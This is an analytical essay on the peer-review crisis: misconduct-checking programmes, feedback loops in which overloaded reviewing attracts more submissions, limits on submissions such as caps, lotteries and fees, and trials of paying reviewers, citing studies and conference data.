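Oransky has suggested rewarding people who find misconduct, much as software companies pay "bug bounties" for errors in their code, according to Mother Jones' *Why Are So Many Studies Being Retracted?*. The ERROR programme, which started at the University of Bern in 2024, pays a reviewer up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check an influential paper for errors of any kind, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how serious the errors are. It also pays the paper's authors for taking part.

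ERROR planned to spend 250,000 francs on 100 papers over four years, or 2,500 francs per paper. Three ordinary reviews at six hours each are worth about $1,250, using the hourly value that Aczel and colleagues calculated for American reviewers, so an ERROR check costs roughly two or three times as much as a normal round of peer review. Checking all 4.7 million articles from 2020 this way would cost nearly 12 billion francs, so the programme only makes sense for important papers.

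Authors have to agree to the check, and those who suspect their work is wrong are probably less likely to. ERROR is therefore better suited to finding honest mistakes than to finding fraud, and its results will probably understate how many errors influential papers contain.

The Medical Evidence Project looks for flawed studies that affect medical guidelines, and it doesn't depend on authors volunteering. Retraction Watch's parent organisation launched it in 2025 with a grant of $900,000 over two years, and the research investigator James Heathers leads it. Choosing papers by their effect on guidelines is promising, because a false trial does the most harm when doctors act on it, whether or not the trial is famous.

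### Lawsuits and uneven attention

Critics of published work can face expensive lawsuits. In August 2023, Gino sued Harvard and the three Data Colada authors for at least $25 million, alleging defamation. A federal judge dismissed her claims against Data Colada in September 2024 but let part of her case against Harvard continue. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

The result is reassuring for people who publish their evidence and explain their reasoning. But it took 13 months to reach, and the bloggers needed lawyers throughout. Supporters donated more than $300,000 towards their defence, which an unknown PhD student with the same evidence might not have been able to raise.

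The French microbiologist Didier Raoult filed a criminal complaint against Bik in 2021 after she criticised his papers. By the end of 2025, 53 of his articles had been retracted and another 162 documents were listed as "investigated", according to the *2025 Annual report* of RetractBase, a database at Spain's national research council.

Bishop thinks publishers are reluctant to retract papers partly because authors might sue, and because every case takes a lot of checking. This reluctance is some evidence that the papers they do retract have serious problems. Universities also struggle with the volume of complaints. Caron, Lye and colleagues (2024), in *The PubPeer conundrum*, discuss the administrative problems that PubPeer comments create for misconduct proceedings.

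Investigators also check some journals more than others. In the data from Ortega and Delgado-Quirós, the top quarter of journals by citation impact published 79% of the problem papers, while the bottom quarter published 0.9%. The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone checks obscure journals, since it would be surprising if they had so few problems. Some of the difference may also be because leading journals publish more papers, or because people who fake results want to publish them somewhere prestigious.

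### Is targeted scrutiny a better use of experts?

Checking some published papers more closely than others may be a good thing when experts are scarce. Many papers have almost no influence, so an error in one of them does little harm. Reviewers have to examine papers before anyone knows which ones will matter, whereas people who investigate errors after publication can concentrate on the papers that have become influential.

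Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and three reviewers spend six hours each on every paper, for a total of 18,000 hours. If 20 of those papers later shape medical guidelines or a lot of further research, experts could spend 100 hours on each, or 2,000 hours in total. A hundred hours is enough to rerun a paper's analysis and try reasonable alternatives.

Keeping track of problems that other people have already found can take even less time. Bishop estimates that one employee could check all the new PubPeer posts for a publisher in about 40 minutes a day. Over 250 working days, that is 167 hours, about the time it takes to do 28 reviews. Investigating the complaints would take much longer, but the publisher would at least know about them.

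The main problem with waiting 2.4 years for a retraction is that other researchers may build on the paper in the meantime and doctors may change their treatments because of it. A Springer Nature journal recently retracted a cancer biology paper that had nearly 200 citations, according to Retraction Watch. Citations are also an imperfect guide to which papers matter, since an obscure fabricated trial can distort a review that combines it with genuine ones. The Medical Evidence Project partly solves this by working backwards from the guidelines.

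Checking a paper after publication is also harder if the journal didn't collect the data, because authors have much less reason to send their files once the paper is in print. Journals that want to rely more on targeted scrutiny should collect data and code before publication, even if nobody has time to look at them until later.

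## How overload lowers the quality of review and attracts more submissions

Some checks can wait until after publication, but journals still have to choose among the papers they receive. What they receive depends partly on how well they choose, because authors take their chances of acceptance into account. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, argue that this can make overload feed on itself:

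1. Submissions rise, so editors ask their best reviewers to do more or invite less suitable people.
2. Reviews become less accurate, and decisions depend more on luck.
3. Weak papers get a better chance of acceptance, and strong papers get a worse one.
4. More authors decide that a long shot is worth taking, and submissions rise again.

### Screening by authors and sorting by reviewers

Bergstrom and Gross use "screening" for authors' decisions about where to send their papers and "sorting" for reviewers' judgements of the papers submitted. Screening takes no reviewer time. For example, an author with a mediocre paper usually doesn't send it to a top journal, because rejection is likely and would waste months.

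Screening works only if authors can tell how good their papers are. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) cites evidence that they can. At ICML, a large machine learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. But authors are far from perfect judges, since co-authors at NeurIPS disagreed about which of their joint papers was better about a third of the time.

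In principle, screening alone could select the best papers by deterring authors from submitting weaker ones. Suppose authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many equally prestigious journals as they like, and those journals have room for 20% of the field's papers. Bergstrom and Gross show that authors would then submit only the best 20%, and would keep trying until a journal accepted them. Reviewers would reject many good papers along the way, because the odds of acceptance would have to be low enough to deter everyone else.

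### Who decides to submit

In the model, an author submits a paper if:

chance of acceptance × benefit of acceptance > cost of submitting

Submitting a paper takes work, and a rejection delays publication. If acceptance is worth ten weeks of work to an author, and the effort and possible delay are together equivalent to two, submitting is worthwhile when the chance of acceptance is above 20%. If AI tools halve that two-week burden, a chance above 10% is enough.

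A paper's chance of acceptance depends on what other authors do. Suppose a field writes 100 papers and its top journal has room for 20. The papers' quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each author's impression of their paper and the reviewers' combined score each equal the paper's true quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. The journal sets its bar so that it accepts exactly 20 papers.

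Bergstrom and Gross use these values to illustrate their model. The table shows the effect of doubling the reviewers' error, halving the cost of submitting, or both. The ranks are based on authors' own impressions.

| | Papers submitted | Chance for the 60th-ranked paper | Chance for the 10th-ranked paper | Quality of accepted papers, compared with the true best 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55 | 18% | 49% | 76% |
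| Noisier reviews | 66 | 21% | 39% | 56% |
| Cheaper submissions | 74 | 15% | 43% | 73% |
| Both | 90 | 17% | 33% | 48% |

The 60th-ranked paper initially has an 18% chance of acceptance, so its author, who needs at least 20%, doesn't submit it. Noisier reviews raise the chance to 21%, and the author submits. If submitting becomes easier instead, the journal receives more papers and raises its standard, which lowers the paper's chance to 15%, but the author still submits because the chance needed has fallen to 10%.

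Making papers easier to submit barely lowers the quality of what the journal accepts, as long as reviewers stay equally accurate. They can still reject most of the extra weak papers, although it takes them more time. Noisier reviews lower quality much more. With these numbers, then, whether easier submission harms the literature depends mostly on whether it makes reviewing worse. In general, though, Bergstrom and Gross find that noisier reviews can leave readers better or worse off.

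### When the loop settles and when it runs away

In the table, the reviewers' error is fixed. Suppose instead that it grows steadily from 1 when authors submit 55 papers to 2 when they submit 90. If the cost of submitting halves, submissions first rise from 55 to 74. The extra papers make the reviews noisier, which attracts more submissions, and the total rises to 84, then 88, and settles at 90. This feedback loop raises the overall increase from 19 papers to 35.

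Extra submissions make reviews worse, which attracts more submissions, but the total levels off because each increase is smaller than the one before. If each extra submission attracted more than one other, submissions would keep rising until everyone submitted everything. Bergstrom and Gross (2025) thought this unlikely under reasonable settings in *Will anyone review this paper?*, an earlier version of their article.

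Liu and Tan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Reviewing is Necessary for Avoiding the Review Death Spiral*, are more pessimistic. They assume that reviews stay equally accurate until submissions exceed reviewers' capacity, and then get noisier in proportion to the overload. In their model, 53% of authors submit at first. When the cost of submitting falls by 60% and reviews get slightly noisier, nearly all authors submit, even though capacity has grown a little. The change is sudden because the stable outcome with fewer submissions disappears once the cost falls below a certain point.

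Liu and Tan chose these numbers as illustrations, so the numbers show that a collapse is possible, but not that one is close. They conclude that preventing a collapse requires more accurate reviewing, and therefore AI assistance. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that extra capacity reduces only the noise caused by overload. Their lab also builds an AI reviewing tool.

Even a loop that settles can prolong a temporary problem. A brief surge of submissions makes reviews noisier, which keeps submissions high after the original cause has gone. Bergstrom and Gross suggest this might help explain why changes in reviewers' behaviour after the COVID-19 pandemic have persisted. Noise also encourages resubmission, because authors learn less about their paper from a rejection when they know that luck played a large part.

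### Less verified knowledge without more papers

The loop depends on a growing number of submissions. In Achim's model, a fixed number of researchers submit one project each, but editors still find it harder to direct reviewers' time to the best work when projects become easier to produce.

Each researcher has a quality, *θ*, that only they know, and chooses the scope of a project, *x*, which the editor can see. The editor announces in advance how deeply reviewers will examine work of each scope (the review depth, *r*). The amount of scientific knowledge a review is expected to establish, *v*, is larger for better researchers, broader projects and deeper reviews. Producing the scope takes resources, *c*, and the researcher wants *v* − *c* to be as large as possible.

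The editor wants to give more valuable scrutiny to the stronger researcher's broad project (H) than to the weaker researcher's narrow one (L). For this to work, the weaker researcher must not want to produce a broad project too:

*v*(*x*_H, *r*_H, *θ*_L) − *v*(*x*_L, *r*_L, *θ*_L) ≤ *c*(*x*_H) − *c*(*x*_L)

The left side is what the weaker researcher would gain from imitating the stronger one, and the right side is the extra cost of doing so. If the gain is 3 and the extra cost is 5, the weaker researcher sticks to the narrow project. If technology halves the extra cost to 2.5, the gain exceeds the cost and the weaker researcher imitates the stronger one.

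If the editor demands more scope to deter imitation, reviewing takes longer. In one version of the model, the planned reviewing time is *x* × *r*, the product of scope and depth, so doubling the scope at the same depth doubles the hours. The editor can also deter imitation by reviewing the broad project less deeply or the narrow one more deeply, but either change moves reviewers' time away from where it would establish the most knowledge.

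Once research is easy enough to produce, making it easier still can't improve the results of even the best editorial policy. At that point every researcher gains by taking part, and the only incentive that still constrains the editor is the one weaker researchers have to imitate stronger ones. Any policy that prevents this imitation would also have prevented it slightly earlier, when imitation was harder, using the same hours and verifying the same amount of knowledge. So the best policy at the earlier time must have been at least as good. Before research gets this easy to produce, further progress can help, because it makes more research worth doing.

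When the average knowledge verified per hour falls, reviewers also give fewer hours, which increases the loss. Suppose the burden of reviewing rises with the square of the hours, and 10% more hours would verify about 5% more knowledge. A loss that would be 3% with fixed hours then becomes about 4%.

None of this loss occurs if the editor can see quality directly, because imitation is then pointless. The result also depends on some less obvious assumptions:

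- Better researchers are more willing to accept a shallower review in exchange for a broader project.
- Verifying extremely broad work takes an unlimited amount of time.

- Technology makes research cheaper to produce but doesn't make checking it easier.

The last assumption is the most questionable, because computers can already check formal proofs and rerun code. Achim finds that better checking tools increase both the amount of verified knowledge and the time reviewers offer, so the outcome depends on which improves faster.

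The theorem is also weaker than the word "bottleneck" suggests. It rules out further gains beyond some point, but the decline can stop if the editor starts treating all researchers alike. The decline continues indefinitely only under an extra assumption, roughly that better researchers' work is especially efficient to verify when it is broad in scope. Society could still benefit overall because research costs less to produce.

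Nobody has fitted this model to data, and real editors don't publish how thoroughly they will review papers of each scope. The model seems more useful as a warning about signals that are hard to fake because they take a lot of effort to produce. Polished writing, for example, already seems to be a poor sign of quality in manuscripts written with AI.

### When readers run out of attention

In *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026), readers, including reviewers, can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it because of who wrote it. Suppose a reader gains 1 point by using a correct result and loses 2 by using a wrong one. Each author's reputation is the chance that their paper is correct.

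| Cost of checking a paper | Ignored if the chance is below | Checked | Trusted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 20–90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50–75% | 75% |
| 0.67 or more | 67% | None | 67% |

When papers take less effort to write, more of them compete for the same total attention, so checking any one means passing over more of the others. Readers still check the same number of papers, but the share they check falls towards zero. They ignore good work by unknown authors and miss mistakes by famous ones.

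The loop makes all reviews noisier, but if Kuhle is right, the choice of whom to check becomes less fair while the average quality of the reviews that people still write might hardly change. Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues (2022) in which referees saw the same paper with different author details. When the only author shown was a Nobel laureate, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when the paper was anonymous and 65% when the only author shown was a junior co-author. This shows that referees rely on reputation, but not that they rely on it more when they are busy.

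Kuhle's result also reverses if checking gets cheaper faster than writing. Readers would then check more unknown authors and more famous ones.

### What the data show so far

Disagreement between NeurIPS committees didn't clearly rise between 2014 and 2021, even though submissions grew more than fivefold. This is only weak evidence against a strong feedback loop because, allowing for chance, the change in the share of papers on which two committees disagreed could be anywhere from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 4.

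NeurIPS also recruited more reviewers as it grew, so each had only three or four papers to review in 2021. The loop depends on how much work suitable reviewers have, not on the size of the conference.

Tang, Handfield and Garcia (2026), in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?*, looked at about 35,000 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. The typical standard deviation of reviewers' scores for the same paper rose from 0.86 points on the ten-point scale in 2017 to 1.18 in 2022. It was 1.19 in 2025, even though submissions had more than tripled since 2022.

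They converted this spread into the noise in each paper's average score and estimated that noise grew with the number of submissions to the power 0.06. Doubling submissions would therefore raise noise by about 4%, and noise would double only if submissions grew about 100,000-fold. Tang and colleagues use a power of 8 in their main simulations, so doubling submissions multiplies noise by 256. They describe this value as illustrative, so the simulations are not evidence that the loop is strong.

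Tang and colleagues treat the low estimate of 0.06 as a lower bound, because ICLR raised the average number of reviews per paper from 3.1 to 4.1 over these years, which hid some of the effect of growth. They also left out 2020, when the spread jumped to 1.40, and attributed the jump to the pandemic. That seems doubtful, because reviewers would have written most of those reviews in late 2019. More fundamentally, the spread measures disagreement rather than error, and overworked reviewers who only skim the abstract might agree with each other more.

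### What would settle the question

The surge in submissions in 2026 doesn't confirm the loop, because submissions would rise as papers became easier to write, even if reviews stayed as accurate as before. Confirming it would require testing, at a venue with overloaded reviewers, whether overload makes reviews less accurate and whether less accurate reviews attract more submissions. ICLR is a good candidate because its submissions are growing much faster than its pool of reviewers.

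To test the first half of the loop, that overload lowers the quality of review, ICLR could send 1,000 papers to two separate committees and measure how often they disagree, to within about 2.6 percentage points. This would add less than 2% to the reviewing if the conference gets the 60,000 submissions expected for 2027. The result would support the loop if the committees disagreed more than those at NeurIPS did in 2021, after allowing for any difference in acceptance rates. But ICLR and NeurIPS differ in other ways, so a better test would randomly assign reviewers at one conference either two papers or six, then compare how consistent and accurate their reviews are. If the heavier load made no difference, that would cast doubt on the loop.

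The second half of the feedback loop requires authors to notice that decisions have become noisier and respond by submitting weaker papers. To test this, conferences could ask authors to rank all their recent papers, including those they held back, and check whether the submitted ones rank lower as decisions get noisier. If reviews got much worse but authors kept holding back the same kinds of papers, overload would still harm peer review, but it wouldn't create the loop that Bergstrom and Gross describe.

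## Limiting what gets reviewed: desk rejection, caps and lotteries

If overload makes reviews worse, a venue that can't find more reviewers can protect review quality by sending fewer papers to the ones it has. Editors can reject weak-looking papers without review, limit how many papers each author submits, charge a submission fee, or choose which papers to review by lottery.

### Desk rejection

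An editor deciding whether to desk-reject a paper usually judges its fit, interest and rigour from the abstract and a skim of the rest. Conferences also desk-reject papers that break their rules, for example by exceeding the page limit or revealing the authors' names. Authors often learn of a desk rejection within days or a few weeks, much sooner than they would get a decision after full review.

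A journal paper that goes to reviewers gets about 2.55 reviews, which take about 15 hours in total at six hours each. A desk rejection that takes an editor half an hour uses about 3% as much expert time. At a large conference, reviewers may do some of this screening too. ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Reviewer Guidelines* tell them to check, before writing anything, whether each paper they receive should be desk-rejected.

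Desk-rejection rates vary widely between journals. Those that use ScholarOne desk-reject 2.49 papers for each one they accept. If editors accept 55% of the papers they send to reviewers, as Publons assumed, desk rejections make up roughly 58% of all submissions to these journals, up from 48% in 2022.

Editors who desk-reject papers may turn away good ones. Suppose an editor rejects half of all submissions on a quick impression that is as reliable as one full review, with an intraclass correlation of 0.34. If quality follows a bell curve, the editor would reject about 11% of the best tenth of papers. A quick impression is probably less reliable than a full review, so the real loss could be larger.

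Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published. Papers that editors had desk-rejected went on to get fewer citations than papers rejected after review, so the editors' quick judgements had some value. But the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without review.

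That is not as bad as it sounds, because leading medical journals desk-reject so many papers that even an editor choosing at random would have turned away many of those 14. Citations also measure influence more than soundness, and some of the papers may have improved before another journal published them. Still, the result suggests that editors, like the NeurIPS committees, are much better at spotting weak papers than exceptional ones.

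Most of the rejected papers found another journal, so the authors mainly lost time. A desk rejection therefore saves one journal 15 hours, but it saves the field much less if the next journal sends the paper to reviewers.

### ACL's cap on reviewed papers

Desk rejection can't contain a surge in submissions if most of the extra papers look respectable. ACL Rolling Review first responded to its surge in language-processing papers by giving submitting authors more reviews to write. In September 2026, it adopted a policy of reviewing only as many papers as its reviewers can handle, starting with the October deadline.

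Under ACL Rolling Review's new rules, authors must name, for each submission, a qualified person who will serve as a reviewer or chair and vouch that the paper is ready for consideration at a top conference. This person doesn't have to be an author, so newcomers can ask an experienced colleague. One person can support at most two submissions, which could mean up to ten reviews. If someone is named on more than two, the organisers choose at random which ones count.

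Papers that don't name someone qualified enter a lottery for the remaining review places, and the organisers desk-reject the losers. Suppose a cycle receives 10,000 submissions, 7,000 name someone qualified, and the reviewers can handle 8,000. The other 3,000 papers would compete for 1,000 places, so each would have a one in three chance of being reviewed.

A named person who can't serve has to find a replacement, or the organisers desk-reject every paper that person supports or co-wrote. They can also penalise or ban accounts that repeatedly submit or endorse poor work. Nobody can be an author on more than 20 submissions per cycle, or first author on more than five.

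The main evidence for the policy is that 38% of May submissions, or about 6,500 papers, came from authors with no available publication record. ACL Rolling Review also describes the 38% as submissions whose authors contributed no reviewing. The two groups overlap heavily, because people usually need a publication record to qualify as reviewers, but they aren't identical. An experienced author can fail to review, and a missing record may just mean an incomplete profile. At three reviews each, these papers would have needed about 19,000 reviews from other people.

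Some authors asked ACL Rolling Review to exempt one submission per newcomer. It replied that most of the authors behind the 38% had submitted only one paper, so the exemption would let in most of the papers that caused the overload. If more people volunteer to review, the lottery will have more places.

This reply is convincing about the numbers, but it doesn't make the rule fair. A newcomer in a well-known lab can easily find someone to vouch for a paper, while an equally good researcher who works alone may have to rely on the lottery. The organisers have tried to reduce this problem by broadening who can qualify as a reviewer. They also propose matching newcomers with mentors and letting people with equivalent experience apply to qualify.

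### Limits on each author

According to Arbuzov and colleagues, ICLR's 2027 policy instead lets an author who has never published at a major venue submit one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. This exception may be easier for ICLR to make because only about 20% of its 2026 submissions came without a reviewer. ICLR also limits every author to 20 submissions, partly to stop newcomers from getting around the rule by adding the same experienced co-author to many papers. CVPR, a computer vision conference, limits authors to 25.

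A cap of 20 papers per author would have affected fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors in the previous cycle. It is a reasonable defence against spam, but it does little about the thousands of people who each submit one or two papers.

The machine learning journal TMLR uses annual submission quotas. A journal that accepts submissions all year can't set a limit per deadline, and an annual quota gives authors a reason to save their submissions for their best work. A monthly limit does this less well if unused submissions expire, because an author with only a weak paper to send that month loses little by submitting it.

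Since 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv has let each person submit at most two new papers per calendar month and have at most three in progress at once. 闻乐 (2026) reports that a rejected paper still counts towards the monthly limit. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

arXiv moderates papers but doesn't peer review them. Its volunteer moderators check that a submission is a proper research paper of interest to the field and belongs in the category its authors chose, and they don't give feedback. This takes much less time than a review, but the volunteers still couldn't keep up. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about one for every 4.5 papers.

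Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told the journalist Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors were sending many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's by days or weeks. Moderators could already limit such people at their discretion. Over the previous year, arXiv had also stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, begun requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing one, and announced one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written papers.

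Total submissions were 4% higher in October, the new limit's first month, than in September, according to Times Higher Education. One month is too short to judge the policy, since submissions vary with the time of year and might have risen further without the limit. Still, the effect will probably be small, because anyone who submits two papers a month or fewer can carry on as before. The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

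The limit could help even if the total keeps rising. Its stated purpose is to share moderators' time fairly, so the better test is whether ordinary authors now wait less.

### Who the limits keep out

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated several limits using a model of reviewing that they had fitted to the two NeurIPS experiments. In the model, better researchers tend to write better papers, and some authors get a paper accepted over three rounds of submissions. Each paper gets three two-hour reviews. The limits included ICLR's new-author rule and two stricter ones. One admits a paper only if at least one author has had a paper accepted before, and the other lets each lead author submit only the two papers they think are best.

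| Limit | Papers blocked | Reviewing hours saved | Best 3% of papers that get accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 91% | – |
| ICLR's new-author rule | 3.6% | about 4% | 89% | 76% |
| Past acceptance required | 10% | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Two papers per lead author | 24% | 24% | 89% | 29% |

ICLR's rule saves very little. NeurIPS submissions grew by 42% last year, and at that rate about six weeks of growth would cancel out a 4% saving. The rule also mostly blocks newcomers, who lead 76% of the blocked papers but make up 29% of the authors.

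Limiting lead authors to two papers saves much more and spreads the burden more evenly. It works because authors hold back papers that are worse on average than the ones they submit. But it keeps out about 6% of the best papers, because some authors write three or more very good ones. The simulation assumes that authors judge their own papers more accurately than a reviewer does, and the benefit would shrink if they didn't.

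The simulated rules based on past acceptances don't improve selection, because a past acceptance is weak evidence of ability. Authors with one are only about a tenth of a standard deviation better than the rest, since the same noisy reviewing decided who got one. This part of the simulation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that newcomers are as able as everyone else. At ICLR in 2026, papers without an author on the programme committee were about half as likely to be accepted as papers with one.

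The model may also underestimate how many papers ICLR's rule will block, because ICLR's organisers expect a much larger share of submissions to lack a reviewer in 2027. Arbuzov and colleagues use the simulation to argue for a different remedy, in which reviewers read most papers only in summary, so they have some interest in the limits appearing ineffective. They are still right that a limit that affects few authors can't save many hours.

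### Removing papers at random

ACL's lottery is a way to share out scarce places. Tang and colleagues suggest a more surprising reason for one, which is that rejecting papers at random before review could make the accepted papers better. If reviewers have fewer papers to read, they may judge the remaining ones more accurately. In the model, the noise in a paper's combined review score is:

noise = *σ* × *w*^*β*

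Here *σ* is the noise when reviewers read everything, *w* is the share of papers that survive the lottery, and *β* is how strongly the noise depends on the workload. If every paper enters a lottery that removes 10%, *w* is 0.9, and the noise falls by 10% if *β* is 1 and by 57% if *β* is 8.

However, the venue still has the same number of places to fill. If it used to accept 10% of submissions, it now has to accept 11.1% of the survivors, including some papers that would have missed the cutoff before. The lottery improves the accepted papers only if better judgement is worth more than the good papers it throws away. Tang and colleagues calculated how large *β* has to be for this to happen, measuring both quality and noise on a scale from 0 to 1:

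| Noise (*σ*) | Acceptance rate | *β* must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 10% | 0.99 |
| 0.065 | 32% | 20 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 32% | 0.49 |

They estimate that the noise at ICLR is 0.065 and that *β* is only 0.06. The first row suggests that *β* would have to be about 16 times larger for a lottery to help. But ICLR accepts around 30% of its submissions, so the second row is more relevant, and it's much worse for the lottery. With so little noise and so many places, even perfect reviewing couldn't make up for losing a tenth of the good papers.

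The noise estimate of 0.065 seems far too low, though. With that little noise, two separate committees' average scores would have a correlation of about 0.95, whereas at NeurIPS the correlation was 0.55 to 0.59. In this model, a noise level of around 0.2 fits those results much better. A venue that accepts 10% of its papers would then need a *β* above 0.20, so removing 10% of the papers would have to reduce noise by about 2%. That is still a larger reduction than the ICLR estimate implies, though that estimate is a lower bound. A lottery for all papers therefore looks unpromising at ICLR, but it could work at a very selective journal with overworked reviewers.

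A lottery would work better if only weak papers entered. Removing a paper that reviewers would almost certainly reject lightens their load with almost no loss, so the best rule in the model is to enter every paper below a certain quality and no others. ACL's lottery may come a little closer to this than a lottery of all papers, if papers without a qualified reviewer are weaker on average, as they were at ICLR.

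Tang and colleagues ask whether authors would enter such a lottery voluntarily. An author who enters bears the whole risk of losing a place but shares the benefit of slightly better reviewing with everyone else. At a conference with 20,000 papers, withdrawing one reduces the load by 0.005%. Authors whose papers have almost no chance of acceptance lose nothing by entering, but those with a modest chance usually stay out, even when the field as a whole would gain if they entered.

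How many authors enter the lottery depends on how much they care about the quality of the literature compared with their own publications. In the model, volunteers achieve more than 80% of the possible improvement if authors put nine times as much weight on the literature as on their own publications, but almost none of it if the weights are reversed. The improvement also roughly halves when the number of authors grows from 100 to 500, which suggests that a voluntary lottery would work less well at the huge conferences that most need relief. These results use the illustrative *β* of 8, so they don't predict how much a real lottery would achieve.

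In the model, a journal that could set the odds freely would reject about 45% of the entrants at random and stop putting effort into its reviews. The accepted papers would still improve if *β* were 8, because the lighter load alone would remove almost all the noise. But with a realistic value, the journal would just have worse reviews. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the odds in advance.

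### Charging authors to submit

A fee makes authors think about whether a paper is worth submitting. Some computer science venues have introduced one, and Tang and colleagues cite the AI conference IJCAI-ECAI 2026 as an example. A venue can choose to charge only for extra papers, so that an author with a single paper pays nothing.

A modest submission fee would mainly discourage papers that are unlikely to be accepted. Three two-hour reviews are worth about $415 at the American rate of $69.25 an hour, so a $100 fee would cover less than a quarter of the reviewing.

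The strongest objection comes from poorer institutions, because a fee screens papers by their authors' budgets as well as by their quality. Suppose a rich lab would pay up to $5,000 for an acceptance, while a poorer university could pay only $500. With a $100 fee, the rich lab submits any paper with more than a 2% chance of acceptance, but the university needs a 20% chance. The fee then keeps out some of the university's better papers while the rich lab still submits very weak ones.

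Waivers for poorer countries would help, but they would not cover badly funded researchers in rich ones, and authors could avoid paying by adding a co-author from an exempt institution. Refunding the fee on acceptance would make it fall mostly on weak papers, since an author with a 50% chance of acceptance would pay $50 on average and one with a 5% chance would pay $95. But authors would still have to find the $100 first and risk losing it, which is hardest for those with the least money.

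Some philosophy journals accept submissions only at certain times of the year. Authors have to wait instead of paying, which is fairer to researchers without a budget. But if authors hold their papers until the journal reopens, the closure delays reviewing without reducing it.

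## Paying reviewers and requiring authors to review

Limits on submissions conserve the reviewing time a venue already has. Some journals have tried to get more by paying reviewers, and the large AI conferences have made reviewing a condition of submitting.

### What happened when journals paid

In *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (2014), Chetty, Saez and Sándor randomly assigned 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* to four groups. The first group had the usual six weeks to write a report, and the second had four. The third had four weeks and got $100 for meeting the deadline. The journal told the fourth group that it would publish how long each referee took.

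Shortening the deadline cut the median review time from 48 days to 36 and cost nothing. A $100 payment cut it by another eight days. Publishing referees' review times had a smaller effect, though it worked especially well on tenured professors, who responded less to money. None of the changes much affected how many referees agreed to review or the quality of their reports.

From September 2023 to March 2024, *Critical Care Medicine* tested whether payment would get more reviews done by alternating every two weeks between ordinary invitations and ones that offered $250. Cotton, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, report that reviewers accepted 53% of the 414 paid invitations and 48% of the 301 unpaid ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 50% of the paid invitations led to a finished review, compared with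 42% of the unpaid ones, which was just statistically significant. Part of the gain came after reviewers accepted, since 94% of those who accepted a paid invitation delivered a review, compared with 88% of those who accepted an unpaid one.

For every 100 invitations that offered payment, the journal paid for about 50 reviews, only about eight more than it would have got for free, so each extra review cost roughly $1,600. The sample was small, so the true cost could be far higher.

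*Biology Open* pays reviewers £220 per manuscript, but it also signs them up in advance and pays only if the review is good enough and on time. It first tried this on 20 manuscripts in late 2024. Reviewers had four working days to write a review, and some got a retainer of £600 a quarter for up to three manuscripts instead of a fee for each one, according to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025). First decisions took an average of 4.6 working days, according to *Biology Open 2024*. In 2025 the journal made the scheme its default for new submissions. The table compares the 2025 results, from Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*, with those of the medical trial.

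| | *Critical Care Medicine*, unpaid | *Critical Care Medicine*, paid | *Biology Open*, unpaid | *Biology Open*, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 48% | 53% | 23% | 67% |
| Invitations leading to a review | 42% | 50% | 20% | 66% |
| Invitations needed per review | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Time taken | 12 days per review (median) | 11 days per review (median) | 37.7 working days to a first decision (mean) | 5.5 working days to a first decision (mean) |

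*Biology Open*'s results look much better, but payment probably caused only part of the difference. Its paid reviewers had already agreed to work quickly for a fee. Anyone who disliked the idea would have refused to join, and the table doesn't include those refusals. A critique of the pilot on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, raises the question of how many people refused at that stage.

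The journal also didn't assign papers to paid review at random. Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, explains that a paper went through ordinary review if nobody under contract had the right expertise, so some of the papers that were hardest to find reviewers for ended up in the unpaid group. The tight deadlines probably helped too, since a shorter deadline worked without payment at the economics journal.

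### Does payment make reviews worse?

A laboratory experiment suggests that it can. In *Does incentive provision increase the quality of peer review?* (2013), Bravo, Squazzoni and Takács had 136 students play an investment game. One player, the "editor", received 10 units of money and decided how much to give to an "author". The experimenters tripled that amount, and the author decided how much to return. A "reviewer" then rated the author as negative, neutral or positive, and the author's next editor saw the rating before investing.

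Authors gave back 24% of their money on average when reviewers were unpaid, 17% when reviewers got a fixed fee, and 9% when there were no reviewers. Paid reviewers were also more lenient, giving positive ratings to authors who had returned about a quarter of their money or less, while unpaid reviewers expected about a third. Bravo and his co-authors think the fee turned a moral duty into a matter of self-interest.

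This is weak evidence about journals. Nobody in the experiment had to read a paper, and reviewers got the fee however badly they did the job, whereas *Biology Open* can refuse to pay. Each version of the game also used just one group of 27 or 28 students, who kept meeting one another, so a difference between versions could simply mean that one group was less trusting.

The field trials don't confirm the laboratory result. Editors at *Critical Care Medicine* gave paid and unpaid reviews the same median score, 75 out of 100, and *Biology Open*'s editors gave fewer low scores to the paid ones. But the *Critical Care Medicine* editors rated only 62% of the reports. In the *Biology Open* pilot, editors used a crude three-level scale and apparently knew which reviewers were paid, as the critique on PREreview points out. More importantly, an editor can find a review useful without knowing what it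 missed. Sending paid and unpaid reviewers the same paper with planted errors would be more informative.

### What it would cost and who would pay

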